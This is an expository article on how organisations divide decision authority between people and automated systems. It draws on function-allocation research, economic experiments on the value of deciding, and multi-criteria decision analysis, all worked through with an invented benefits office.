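# Allocating decision authority between humans and machines under conflicting objectives

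## What it means to allocate a decision

Allocating a decision means determining who or what has the authority to make it. Once software can make decisions that people used to make, an organisation has to choose which ones to leave to its staff, which to give to the software and which should involve both. Engineers have studied a version of this question since the early 1950s as function allocation, the division of a system's work between its operators and its equipment. Economists study a related problem, delegation, in which one party lets another choose on its behalf. In both fields, the difficulty is that people have several objectives, and the arrangement that best serves one tends to serve another less well.

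A hypothetical benefits office decides claims from people who have lost their jobs or fallen ill. Caseworkers now read each claim, and claimants wait weeks for an answer. A program could decide the same claims in minutes, at little cost, and would treat identical files the same way. But it would have only the form to go on, whereas a caseworker can phone and learn that a payslip is missing because the employer went bankrupt. A refused claimant may also want a person who can explain the refusal and has to defend it. The office can test whether the program or the caseworkers make fewer wrong decisions, but no test of the program can determine how many extra weeks of waiting a proper hearing is worth.

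### The separate parts of a decision

"Letting the machine decide" can describe different arrangements, because a decision has several parts, which different parties can hold. In the invented office, someone has the task of gathering the documents and working out the claimant's income. Someone gives advice by recommending a grant or a refusal. Someone has decision authority, the right to settle the claim. A supervisor may have to approve the result before it takes effect, or may hold a veto, the power to stop it. If the supervisor does nothing, a claim that needs approval waits, while a claim that is only open to veto goes through. Finally, someone has to answer for the outcome, which means giving reasons for it and bearing the consequences if it was wrong.

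Different people and systems can hold these parts of a decision. For example, an outside firm's software might calculate the income, a language model draft the recommendation, a caseworker decide, a team leader approve refusals, the fraud unit hold a veto over payments, and the head of the agency answer for all of it in court.

Decisions are split in the same way in a nuclear control room, under time pressure. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a review by staff of the US nuclear regulator, describes what happens when a tube breaks inside a steam generator, where hot reactor water boils a separate supply of water. The reactor will probably shut itself down, and if it doesn't, the operator shuts it down by hand. The operator then follows written procedures to isolate the damaged generator by closing valves and redirecting water. Meanwhile, natural circulation carries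 cooling water over the fuel without anyone having to control it. So the automatic system decides whether to shut down, with the operator as back-up. The operator is very busy in the minutes that follow but decides little, because whoever wrote the procedures had already made most of those choices.

Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, conclude that authority attaches to particular actions. An actor may have permission to propose, recommend, execute, approve, redirect, stop, reassign or escalate, and having one of these permissions does not imply having the others. Job titles can mislead in the scientific teams of people and AI agents they study, because an agent called a "critic" may find a flaw in an experiment but have no power to halt it. In Co-Scientist, one of the systems they examine, AI agents generate and rank hypotheses, and a human scientist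 chooses which hypotheses to test in the laboratory.

Responsibility for the outcome is the part of a decision most easily separated from the others, and separating it has the worst results. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote that the classic approach to automating industrial plants leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, and argued that automation may expand the problems with human operators that designers hoped to eliminate. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors when society still holds them responsible for what the system does. Having a person sign off does not solve this problem, because whoever authorises an action also needs access to the relevant uncertainty and an effective chance to alter, limit or refuse it, as *Executive Judgement in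 AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) argues. It adds that different roles may commission a system, maintain its evidence, approve its use and act on its output, and that each should be accountable in proportion to its influence and control.

### From the Fitts list to stages of automation

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control for the US National Research Council. One page of it held eleven statements comparing people with the machines of the day. On the human side stood six abilities:

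- detecting very faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns
- improvising
- storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgment

Machines had five:

- responding quickly and applying force smoothly
- doing repetitive work
- storing information briefly and then erasing it completely
- reasoning deductively, which included computation
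- doing many things at once

*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) explains that the list, taken literally, recommends automating whatever machines do better and leaving the rest to people. But Fitts and his nine co-authors warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do, and they mentioned that cost, training and the upkeep of skills might also matter. Their warning was right, since people can no longer be assumed to be better than machines at storing information for long periods or perceiving patterns.

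The list gave engineers a yes-or-no choice for each function. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank offered more options in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles that set out ten levels of automation. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that they meant to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and never intended the levels as a guide to design. The table below roughly follows the version that Mackeprang, Müller-Birn and Stauss adapted from later work in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human—Computer Configurations* (2019). The right-hand column shows what each level implies for the person.

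| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Everything |
| 2 | Lays out all the alternatives | Choosing among them |
| 3 | Cuts them down to a few | Choosing from a shortlist |
| 4 | Suggests one | Taking or leaving the advice |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person agrees | Approval |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | Veto |
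| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learning of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it determines that it should | Whatever the computer reports |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

The levels differ along more than one dimension. Between levels 2 and 4, only the computer's advice changes. Levels 5 and 6 introduce human approval and veto. From level 7 upwards, the computer always decides, and the levels differ in what it tells the person about the decision.

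*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. In the invented benefits office, software could fetch wage records, calculate income and send out payments without human involvement, while a caseworker decides every claim. The office would be heavily automated, but no machine in it would have decision authority. Under the model, designers also examine how each arrangement would affect the people working in it, then judge it on criteria such as reliability, operating cost and safety. Designers therefore have to consider several aims, but the model gives no rule for what to do when the criteria conflict.

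### Why skill does not settle authority

Asking who is better at a task works when there is only one measure of better. In the invented office, the program is faster and more consistent, while the caseworker is better at finding out what the form left out. Asking which is better overall hides a judgment about how much each of these strengths matters. The Fitts list provides no way to weigh them. De Winter and Dodou note that its omissions include safety, economic utility, job satisfaction, social values and the organisation around the work, as well as the awkward cases in which both parties do a task well or neither does.

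They still defend the list as a scientific theory. In their view, it captures the most important regularity of automation, that functions go to machines when machines perform them better, and a model that tried to include every other influence would lose its generality. This is persuasive as a claim about what organisations tend to do, but an office choosing an allocation needs to know what it ought to automate, and it cannot infer that from what most offices end up automating.

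Comparing skills also assumes that the work stays the same no matter who or what does it. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker, whom de Winter and Dodou cite among the critics, objected that using a computer's strength creates new strengths and weaknesses in people, often unexpected ones, rather than simply replacing a human weakness. For instance, caseworkers who see only difficult claims may lose their sense of what an ordinary one looks like.

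For some decisions, skill does not determine who should decide. A surgeon may know better than the patient whether an operation is wise, but the patient still decides. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026), a paper on AI agents that produce designs and documents, separates correctness from authority because evidence can support an action without giving the system permission to take it, however high the model's confidence.

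### Formal and real authority

A single scale of automation also wrongly treats every gain in automation as a loss of human control. Shneiderman (2020) separated the two into independent dimensions and proposed that designers aim for high levels of both. A modern lift, for example, does all the moving and stopping, while the passenger chooses the floor. The scale leaves out who has the right to switch the automation on. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* points out that this right can belong to the operator, the computer or both, in which case each suggests changes for the other to approve.

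Even a complete chart of who may do what may not show who actually decides. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) defined formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors that they can seldom control. Top executives may in turn influence the board, and they often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. The cause is unequal information, since a superior who knows little about a choice does better to accept her subordinate's proposal than to risk picking something worse.

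The same reasoning applies when the subordinate is software. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system that proposes the menu of options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Suppose the invented office requires a caseworker to approve each of the program's decisions but allows no time to open the files. This is level 5 on the ten-level scale, with a person in charge, although the program effectively decides. Zheng and colleagues call such a checkpoint ceremonial. They count approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks and override the recommendation in practice. These conditions matter even more because of automation bias, people's tendency to go along with a machine. Conversely, if the program has the formal right to decide but caseworkers enter the data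 and have learned which entries produce a grant, the caseworkers still have much of the real authority.

Authority also depends on who receives a program's output. If the recommendation goes to the team leader but not to the caseworker who interviewed the claimant, the caseworker loses influence even though their job description hasn't changed. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) treats this routing as one measure of how a firm allocates authority. A machine also cannot easily detect that the organisation chart is out of date. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a consumer-goods company lets an AI agent screen discount requests. The agent correctly follows the official permissions and blocks a new regional director, but it cannot recognise that the company actually relies on someone with no formal authority in the system to make these decisions.

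### The options between human-only and machine-only

For the invented office, the usual possibilities look like this:

- A caseworker decides every claim without software.
- The program gathers and analyses the evidence, and a caseworker decides.
- The program recommends a decision, and a caseworker decides.
- The program's decision takes effect once a caseworker approves it.
- The program's decision takes effect unless a caseworker vetoes it within a set time.
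- The program decides the claims it can settle with confidence and passes the others to a caseworker, an arrangement known as referral.
- The program may grant a claim, but only a caseworker may refuse one.
- The program decides every claim, and a caseworker hears appeals.
- The program decides every claim, with no appeal to a person.

*What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, a paper by the regulator's staff, reports that approval and veto are the arrangements most often recommended in the literature on control rooms and similar settings. Referral and the grant-only rule do not fit on the ten-level scale, because they divide the claims among deciders instead of setting one degree of automation for all of them. An office that uses referral runs at or near level 10 for some claims and much lower for others, so an average level would not describe how it handles either group.

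A middle option between manual and automatic work can be a poor choice. In a laboratory control task, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) found that people and computers generating options jointly did worse than either did alone. The arrangements therefore have to be compared on the aims at stake. Mackeprang and colleagues did this for software that extracts information from written ideas. They evaluated several configurations between fully manual and fully automatic work, looking for an acceptable compromise between high quality and low human effort.

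Decision analysis, the study of how to choose between options that differ in several ways, describes such comparisons using objectives, attributes and options. An objective is something the decision-makers want more or less of, such as fewer wrong decisions. An attribute is the scale they use to measure success on that objective, such as wrong decisions per 1,000 claims. Here, an option is one complete allocation, such as referral with a stated rule for which claims go to a caseworker.

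An option is dominated if another option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If caseworker approval were slower than referral and no better on errors, cost or anything else the office cares about, the office could drop caseworker approval without debating values. The remaining options each have some advantage over every other, so choosing among them requires weighting the objectives.

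A weight is the relative worth of moving one attribute from its worst to its best level in the range being considered. It depends on that range as well as on how much people care about the objective in general. If the slowest option takes only a day longer than the fastest, waiting time should carry little weight in the choice, even if claimants hate waiting.

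## Which objectives count, and whether deciding has value in itself

People can only weight the objectives they have thought of. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, report that people facing real decisions with serious personal consequences often fail to name up to half of the objectives they later call important. The lists they write also mix things they want with ways of getting them. This distorts the weighting, because an aim that appears twice under different names counts twice.

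In *Value-Focused Thinking*, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney argues that people should begin a decision with what they care about, and use that both to judge the options and to invent better ones. Usually they find a few options first, then ask what is good or bad about each. The invented benefits office would compare two options if it began by asking whether to buy the program. Had it begun with the aim of giving claimants the right answer soon, it might have thought of letting the program grant claims at once and sending every likely refusal to a caseworker.

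### Asking why until the answers run out

Keeney calls an objective fundamental if it matters in itself, and a means objective if it matters only because it helps to achieve something else. You can tell them apart by repeatedly asking why an objective matters. For example, a company planning an oil pipeline wants its crews to follow safety procedures because that makes for sound construction, which makes accidents less likely, which saves lives. There is no further reason why saving lives matters, so that objective is fundamental. Asking how an objective can be achieved leads in the other direction, from fundamental objectives to means. *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018), which collects such questions from a textbook by Clemen and Reilly, also includes "What do you mean by that?" for clarifying vague aims.

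If nobody asks stakeholders what they value, a convenient measurement can replace objectives that were never written down. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Keeney wrote that people who developed air pollution standards usually looked at parts per million of various pollutants. If they had asked stakeholders what they valued, they would have heard about health, visibility and jobs.

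The chain of means and ends has no natural stopping point, though. According to a summary of Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking*, an end in one decision is a means in another. Short waits matter to claimants because rent falls due, and missing a rent payment matters because of its consequences. The office has to stop somewhere, and waiting time is a sensible place because the office can predict how each allocation would change it but has little hope of predicting the effect on claimants' health.

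To fill the list, Keeney advises having each person write a wish list alone, because people in a group anchor on one another's suggestions. They then try to double its length, and look through possible options and consequences for anything good or bad they left out. Outside parties do the same. For the office, that would include claimants, who might mention things a manager wouldn't, such as not having to tell the same story to four people.

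### Four tests, and an aim counted twice

Decision analysts check the resulting list in four ways. The list should be complete, so that the people choosing consider two options equally good if they have the same results on every objective. It should count nothing twice. Each objective needs a scale on which someone can measure or predict an option's results. The objectives should also be separable, meaning that the value of a gain on one does not depend on the results on the others. A quick appeal fails this last test because it matters a great deal if the program wrongly refuses one claim in five, but very little if the program hardly ever errs. The office could fix this by measuring appeal speed and wrongful refusals on one scale, such as the weeks that wrongly refused claimants go without money.

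Counting something twice is the easiest of these mistakes to make, and Keeney specifically warns against scoring means objectives alongside the fundamental objectives they serve. Suppose that in the invented office the program, deciding alone, gets 60 claims in 1,000 wrong and answers the same day. If the program recommends and a caseworker decides, 40 in 1,000 are wrong and the answer takes three weeks. On each attribute, the better option scores 1 and the worse scores 0. The office judges that saving three weeks is worth slightly more than avoiding 20 wrong decisions per 1,000, so it gives waiting a weight of 0.55 and errors a weight of 0.45. Letting the program decide alone then scores 0.55, and having a caseworker decide scores 0.45.

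Then a board member adds "human oversight" as a third objective, as important as errors. The weights, rescaled to add up to 1, become 0.38 for waiting and 0.31 each for errors and oversight. The caseworker wins by 0.62 to 0.38, although nobody has learned anything new about either option. If the board member wants oversight because it catches wrong decisions, the scoring counts the same 20 decisions twice.

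The board member may have another reason for valuing oversight. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing whether something is good in itself by imagining it alone, without its consequences. The office can do something similar by supposing that both arrangements made 40 errors, took equally long and cost the same. If the board member no longer minds which one the office adopts, she valued oversight only as a means to those results, and it should come off the list. If she still wants a caseworker to decide, oversight belongs on the list, but its weight should reflect only that remaining preference and may be much less than 0.31.

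### Arguments that a person's decision has worth of its own

The argument from autonomy begins with the premise that running one's own life is part of living well, whatever the results. John Stuart Mill called liberty "one of the elements of wellbeing", and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum holds that central human capabilities, including freedom of choice, have value in themselves. The second premise is that running one's life includes making the decisions that shape it. If both premises hold, a machine that makes those decisions for someone takes something away from that person, even when it chooses better.

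This conclusion does not carry over easily to the benefits office. The decision affects the claimant's life, but it was the caseworker's to make, so moving it to a program leaves the claimant about as autonomous as before. The argument is stronger where a machine takes over people's own choices, such as how to invest their savings. Even then, a person exercises her autonomy when she freely hands the choice to a machine and can take it back.

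Other arguments concern the skill of the person who decides. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) treats autonomy within a field as having two components, skilled competence, which is the ability to make informed judgments in that field, and the capacity to form genuine values and preferences there. One could then argue for human control on the grounds that exercising good judgment is part of what makes work worth doing, and that people lose this judgment if machines make the decisions that would exercise it.

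The premise about practice is plausible, but on its own it only supports valuing skill as a means. The office needs caseworkers who can step in when the program fails, and that need should be counted under the objective of avoiding errors. If skill is valuable in itself, caseworkers get most of the benefit, while claimants bear any extra mistakes. Few patients would accept a worse diagnosis to keep their doctor in practice. Caseworkers could also train on old files, although this may not replace everything they get from deciding real cases. When a caseworker decides whether a missed deadline was excusable, and someone's rent depends on it, she also works out what she thinks a fair excuse is.

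A third argument is that when an office refuses someone money, it should give its reasons through somebody who has to stand by them. Only a person can do that, because a program has nothing to lose if its reasons are bad and no conscience for a claimant to appeal to. On this view, even a correct refusal by a program fails the claimant. The argument is weakest where it assumes that the person who answers for a decision must also have made it. Someone else could have made it, or a program could, provided that the person who answers can look at the case again and reverse the decision. Nor does a human decision guarantee honest reasons, since caseworkers can also make up a justification afterwards.

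This argument is still the most useful one for the invented office because it leads to a measurable objective: the share of refused claimants who can, within, say, a week, reach a person with the power to reverse the refusal. A program with a good appeals process might score as well on that measure as a caseworker who decides every claim.

### What people pay to decide for themselves

Economists have tried to measure how much people value deciding by observing what they give up for it. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a method that separates the value of the right to decide from the value of what it brings. A "principal" starts with the right to run a project and can delegate it to an "agent". Whoever holds the right chooses one of two versions of the project and an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance of success.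 Higher effort costs more. The principal also states the lowest effort by the agent at which she would delegate. At that level, she should be indifferent between delegating the right and keeping it.

Keeping control and delegating then each amount to a lottery. *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020), which reused the design, gives an example. A principal who keeps control has a 50% chance of 195 points and otherwise gets 75. If she delegates at her stated minimum, she has a 40% chance of 190 and otherwise gets 100. Later in the session, she values both lotteries without knowing where they came from. Suppose she values the first at 140 points and the second at 160. She treated the two as equal when the first came with the right to decide, so that right must have been worth 20 points to her.

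In a 2013 version of their paper, Bartling and colleagues reported that principals valued the delegation lotteries on average 16.7% more than the control lotteries. Most principals put a positive value on deciding, and that value rose with the stakes.

Ferreira and his co-authors ran the experiment in France and Japan and replaced some of the agents with a bot, which always chose the project version that paid it more and set its effort at random. People still paid a premium to keep control, about 37 points in France and 41 in Japan, compared with about 19 in Japan when the agent was human. In another group, the bot decided on behalf of a passive person whose earnings were also at stake. By comparing the groups, they could separate the wish to be free of other people's decisions, to have power over others, and to carry out one's own decision. Only the last had a clear effect in either country.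 Neri and Rommeswinkel, using a different design, had found that people valued independence from others instead, so the motive remains unsettled.

Some of what looks like love of control may be overconfidence, because people who wrongly think they will do better than the machine keep the decision to get better results. To account for this, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, briefly showed participants quiz questions, some for themselves and some for a partner, and asked them to estimate the chance that each of them would answer correctly. Participants then chose whether to bet on their own answer or the partner's. Given these estimates, they should have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time to earn the most. They did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

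In the 2012 working version, whose figures differ somewhat, participants would have bet on themselves in 50% of choices if their beliefs had been accurate. Their actual beliefs justified doing so in 56.3% of choices, and they did so in 59.9%. Owens and colleagues therefore attributed about two-thirds of the excess over 50% to overconfidence and one-third to a preference for control. The preference mattered mostly when the two chances of success were close. When they differed by more than 20 percentage points, people almost always took the better bet.

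If participants were more confident than they reported, overconfidence explains part of that remaining third too. Freundt, Herz and Kopp, in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), object to this kind of inference in general, because whatever a study measures poorly ends up looking like a preference. Their own method greatly reduces the influence of confidence in one's skill. For each of 1,422 people, they found two lotteries that the person valued equally, then asked what the person would pay to choose between them instead of having someone else choose.

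The average was 5.0% of the expected value at stake, and the average hides a split:

| What participants did | Share of participants | Average payment, as a share of expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to choose for themselves | 53.8% | 14% |
| Paid nothing either way | 19.1% | 0% |
| Paid to have someone else choose | 27.1% | 9% |

The average premium fell by half when a coin toss replaced the other person. Freundt and colleagues suggest that people may mind less about giving up a choice when no other human gets to make it. The Japanese results with the bot suggest the opposite, so it is too early to say that people give up decisions more readily to a machine than to another person.

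Experiments with more capable delegates had similar results. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, offered participants a human and an AI delegate for hiring and forecasting decisions. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew the delegates performed better, but they delegated more to the AI. This suggests that some apparent distrust of algorithms is reluctance to give up decisions to anyone. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, found that people held on to choices about both gains and losses, even after accounting for how well they thought they could choose, and many seemed to know that this was costing them money.

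The reluctance is far from universal. In a lottery experiment described in TWI's *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, most people were happy from the start to let an algorithm maximise their expected winnings, but clearly fewer accepted one that tried to guess their tastes from earlier choices. Gabi Schaap and colleagues (2025) found little default aversion to algorithms in three experiments with 841 people, who traded control against benefits differently for money and for romance. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites evidence that people accept algorithms that far outperform them if they can slightly adjust the result.

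The experiments' main limitation for the invented office is that participants were deciding about their own earnings, whereas a caseworker decides about someone else's. When Ferreira and his co-authors did give the principal power over another person's earnings, that power added no clear value. The experiments also show that people want control, but not that control is good for them. Owens and his co-authors note that losing money through a mistaken belief plainly leaves people worse off, while giving up money to keep control may not. An office that wants to respect claimants' preferences could reasonably count a claimant's own choice between a human and a machine decision as an objective, but none of these results justifies giving a large weight to the caseworker's control.

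### Sorting values before scoring them

*Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* (2026) proposes sorting values by kind before anyone scores an option. Axiology is the philosophical study of value, and MCDA (multi-criteria decision analysis) is a family of methods for comparing options on several objectives. Intrinsic values, such as dignity, justice, autonomy and privacy, deserve respect for their own sake. Instrumental values, such as accuracy and efficiency, matter for what they help achieve. Relational values, such as trust and accountability, arise between people, institutions and AI systems. An earlier version, *Axiology and the Evolution of Ethics in the Age of AI* (2025), had no relational category.

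Under the framework, intrinsic values act mainly as constraints that an option must meet regardless of its other merits. An AI system that falls below the minimum on dignity is excluded before scoring, however accurate it is. People who hold that certain decisions must never go to a machine reason in much the same way. Stakeholders then score the remaining options, add up the weighted scores, and check how much the weights would have to change for a different option to win.

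The paper applies this to a hypothetical hospital choosing between two diagnostic systems. System A is more accurate, but it needs a lot of patient data and performs unevenly across demographic groups. On a scale from 1 to 4, it scores 4 for accuracy, 2 for privacy and 2 for fairness. System B scores 3 for accuracy and 4 for both privacy and fairness. With the paper's illustrative weights, B wins in four of five clinical settings, and A wins only in the emergency department, by 3.4 to 3.3. A scores higher than B only when accuracy has more than two-thirds of the total weight.

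But this example departs from the framework's rule. The paper classes privacy as intrinsic, yet the hospital sets no minimum for it and lets enough accuracy make up for a poor privacy score. For simplicity, the example also leaves out relational values, so it doesn't test the category that the new version added.

Sorting objectives into categories can settle the dispute over human control before anyone has argued about it. Suppose the benefits office classes "a caseworker decides" as a matter of autonomy. It then becomes a constraint, and the office must reject the program no matter how many errors it would prevent. If the office classes it as accountability, it is weighed against speed and cost. If the office classes it as accuracy, it drops off the list, because the office already counts wrong decisions. Even accuracy is hard to place, since wrongly refusing someone a benefit is an injustice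 to that person, and justice is an intrinsic value. The paper describes its categories as overlapping and offers them as an aid to analysis. The office still couldn't know which category the board member's objective belongs in until she explained why she wants a caseworker to decide.

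## Scoring and weighting the options

Once an office knows its objectives, it can estimate how well each allocation would meet each one. Suppose the invented benefits office has narrowed its choice to four allocations and four objectives, and has replaced its first guesses with fuller estimates, which are also invented.

| | A: caseworkers decide all claims | B: program recommends, caseworker decides | C: program decides clear claims, caseworkers the rest | D: program decides all, with appeal to a caseworker |
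|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions per 1,000 claims | 90 | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Days waiting | 60 | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| Euros per claim | 200 | 210 | 100 | 40 |
| Claims decided by a person who has read the file | 100% | 70% | 30% | 5% |

The last row measures what caseworkers do, regardless of who signs the decision. Under option B, a caseworker signs every decision but reads only 70% of the files. The board values human decisions for their own sake, apart from their effect on the other three rows.

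No option dominates another. A leaves the most decisions to humans, C makes the fewest errors, and D is the fastest and cheapest. B is not the best on any criterion, but it makes fewer errors than A and leaves more decisions to humans than C or D.

### Adding up the scores

The usual way to combine the objectives is the additive model, which Keeney and Raiffa (1993) set out in *Decisions with multiple objectives*, a book first published in 1976:

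V(a) = w₁v₁(x₁(a)) + w₂v₂(x₂(a)) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ(a))

Here, a is an option and x₁(a) is its level on the first attribute, such as 80 wrong decisions per 1,000. The value function v₁ turns that level into a score from 0 (the worst level in the range) to 1 (the best). The weight w₁ multiplies that score, and the weights add up to 1. An option therefore scores 0 overall if it has the worst level on every attribute, and 1 if it has the best level on every attribute.

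The simplest value function is a straight line, on which each wrong decision avoided adds the same amount. Wrong decisions range from 90 to 60, so B, with 80, has come a third of the way and scores 0.33. Suppose the invented office's board has agreed to give errors a weight of 0.4 and the other objectives 0.2 each. (Getting weights from people is hard, and different groups may well give different ones.) The scores are then as follows:

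| | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 0.4 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Waiting | 0.2 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Cost | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Decided by a person | 0.2 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

C has the highest total, although it is best on only one objective. The total means that C is, on average under the board's weights, 73% of the way from the worst to the best level among these four options, not 73% of the way to an ideal service.

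Analysts use the same sum for much larger choices. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) mentions a study for the US Air Force that scored 43 proposed systems on 134 attributes.

### The prices hidden in the weights

Because one objective is measured in euros, the weights imply a price for each of the others. In the invented office, cost has a weight of 0.2 over a range of 170 euros per claim, so saving one euro on every claim adds 0.2/170, or about 0.0012, to an option's total. One fewer wrong decision per 1,000 claims adds 0.4/30, or about 0.0133, which is as much as saving 11.33 euros on each of the 1,000 claims. The board is therefore in effect willing to pay about 11,300 euros to avoid one wrong decision. By the same arithmetic, it would pay about 3 euros to shorten one claimant's wait by a day, and about 179 euros to have a person decide one claim.

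Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as how much must be gained on one objective to compensate for doing less well on another. Bell, Keeney and Raiffa (1977), in *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions*, warn that there is no "magic formula" for making such trade-offs. A trade-off is much easier to argue about when it is stated as a price than as a weight. Few board members could tell whether a weight of 0.4 is too high, but they could have a view on whether sparing one claimant a wrong decision is worth 11,300 euros. One might object that wrongly refusing a claim is worse than wrongly granting one, so the two shouldn't have the same price.

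The price of 179 euros is for the human decision alone. Moving from C to A would cost 100 euros more per claim, and caseworkers would decide another 70% of claims, so each extra human decision would cost 143 euros. That is less than 179, so the board should keep A if nothing else changed. But A also leads to 30 more wrong decisions per 1,000 claims, a loss of 340 euros per claim at the board's prices, and claimants wait 40 days longer, a loss of another 124 euros.

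D comes much closer to C. C makes fewer errors than D, which is worth 113 euros per claim, and leaves more decisions to humans, which is worth another 45 euros. D has a shorter wait, which is worth 46 euros, and costs 60 euros less. Overall, C is ahead by about 52 euros per claim.

The board could compare options without setting weights by using a method called even swaps. Bouyssou and Pirlot's *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* illustrates it with a consultant choosing between five offices to rent. He drops one office that another dominates, and a second whose only advantage over a rival is being slightly cheaper. He then decides that having another 8% of his clients nearby would exactly make up for five more minutes of commuting. He uses this trade-off to adjust one office's figures so that all the remaining offices have the same commute, which he can then ignore. He continues in this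 way until one office dominates the rest. This works well for a handful of options, but if a new office comes on the market, he has to answer a new round of questions. The method also gives him only a recommendation, without a model that a colleague could check or vary.

Smith and Dyer point out that constant prices hold only if what someone would pay for an improvement doesn't depend on how much money they already have. A young doctor choosing between jobs, for example, might give up more salary to live in San Francisco if the salaries on offer were higher. They also note that in the public sector, the expert whose preferences matter for some attributes may be far removed from the organisation that pays. In the invented office, caseworkers know what a wrong refusal does to a family, while the finance ministry worries about the budget.

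If an office changes its options but keeps its weights, the prices implied by those weights can also change. The weight on an attribute should grow with the attribute's range, as *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* states. Suppose the invented office rules out D. The cheapest remaining option costs 100 euros per claim, so the range for cost shrinks from 170 euros to 110, while the range for errors stays the same. If the board keeps its weights of 0.4 and 0.2, the price of a wrong decision falls from about 11,300 euros to 7,300, although nobody on the board has changed their mind about wrong decisions. To keep the old price, the board would have to lower the weight on cost relative to the weight on errors.

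### How far the weights can move

The board can't be sure that 0.2 is exactly the right weight for human decisions. Break-even analysis finds how far a weight can move before a different option wins. If the hypothetical office raises the weight on human decisions and shrinks the other three in proportion, option A overtakes option C when that weight passes about 0.53.

The same point can be calculated in euros. A's only advantage over C is that a person decides another 70% of claims. Its disadvantages in errors, waiting and cost add up to 564 euros per claim at the board's prices. So A is the better option only if a human decision is worth more than 564/0.7, or about 805 euros, which is four times what the office pays for a caseworker to decide a claim under A. Someone might well value a human decision that highly when it is about taking a child into care, but the figure would be harder to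 defend for a routine sick pay claim.

The other weights have break-even points too:

| Objective | Weight now (and price) | C loses when the weight | Winner then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 0.40 (11,300 euros each) | falls below 0.27 (6,200 euros) | D |
| Waiting | 0.20 (3.10 euros a day) | passes 0.35 (6.50 euros) | D |
| Cost | 0.20 | passes 0.32 | D |
| Decided by a person | 0.20 (179 euros per claim) | passes 0.53 (805 euros) | A |

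The weight on human decisions affects the result least. Even if that weight were zero, C would still beat D, by 0.84 to 0.83, because C makes fewer errors. The choice between them depends mainly on how bad a wrong decision is compared with a longer wait and a higher cost.

Changing one weight at a time can make a result look more robust than it is. Danielson warns in *Foundations of Computational Decision Analysis* (2023) that one-dimensional analyses can miss combinations of changes that matter. In the invented office, suppose the weights were 0.30 for errors, 0.26 each for waiting and cost, and 0.18 for human decisions. No weight has reached its break-even point in the table, but together they put D ahead, 0.72 to 0.70.

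### An option that no weights can make best

B is undominated, but with linear values it doesn't come first under any set of weights. If the invented office drew lots to handle 57% of claims under A and 43% under C, people would decide 70% of claims, as they do under B. But wrong decisions would fall from 80 to 77 per 1,000, the average wait from 50 to 43 days, and the cost per claim from 210 to 157 euros. The mixture is better than B on three objectives and ties on the fourth, so it scores at least as well as B under any weights.

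With linear values, the mixture's score is an average of A's and C's scores, so A or C must score at least as high as the mixture, and therefore at least as high as B. The mixture and B tie only if human decisions have all the weight, and in that case A has the highest score.

*Decision Methods and Models*, a set of university lecture notes, calls options like B unsupported and notes that the weighted sum method finds only supported ones. A computer that searches thousands of possible allocations by trying different weights will therefore never return an option like B. In *Convexlikeness and Supportedness in Quadratic Multiobjective Optimization*, Eichfelder, Kugelmann and Yildirim (2026) study when weighted sums do capture the relevant undominated points, and note that such sums often provide a first workable approximation of the full set.

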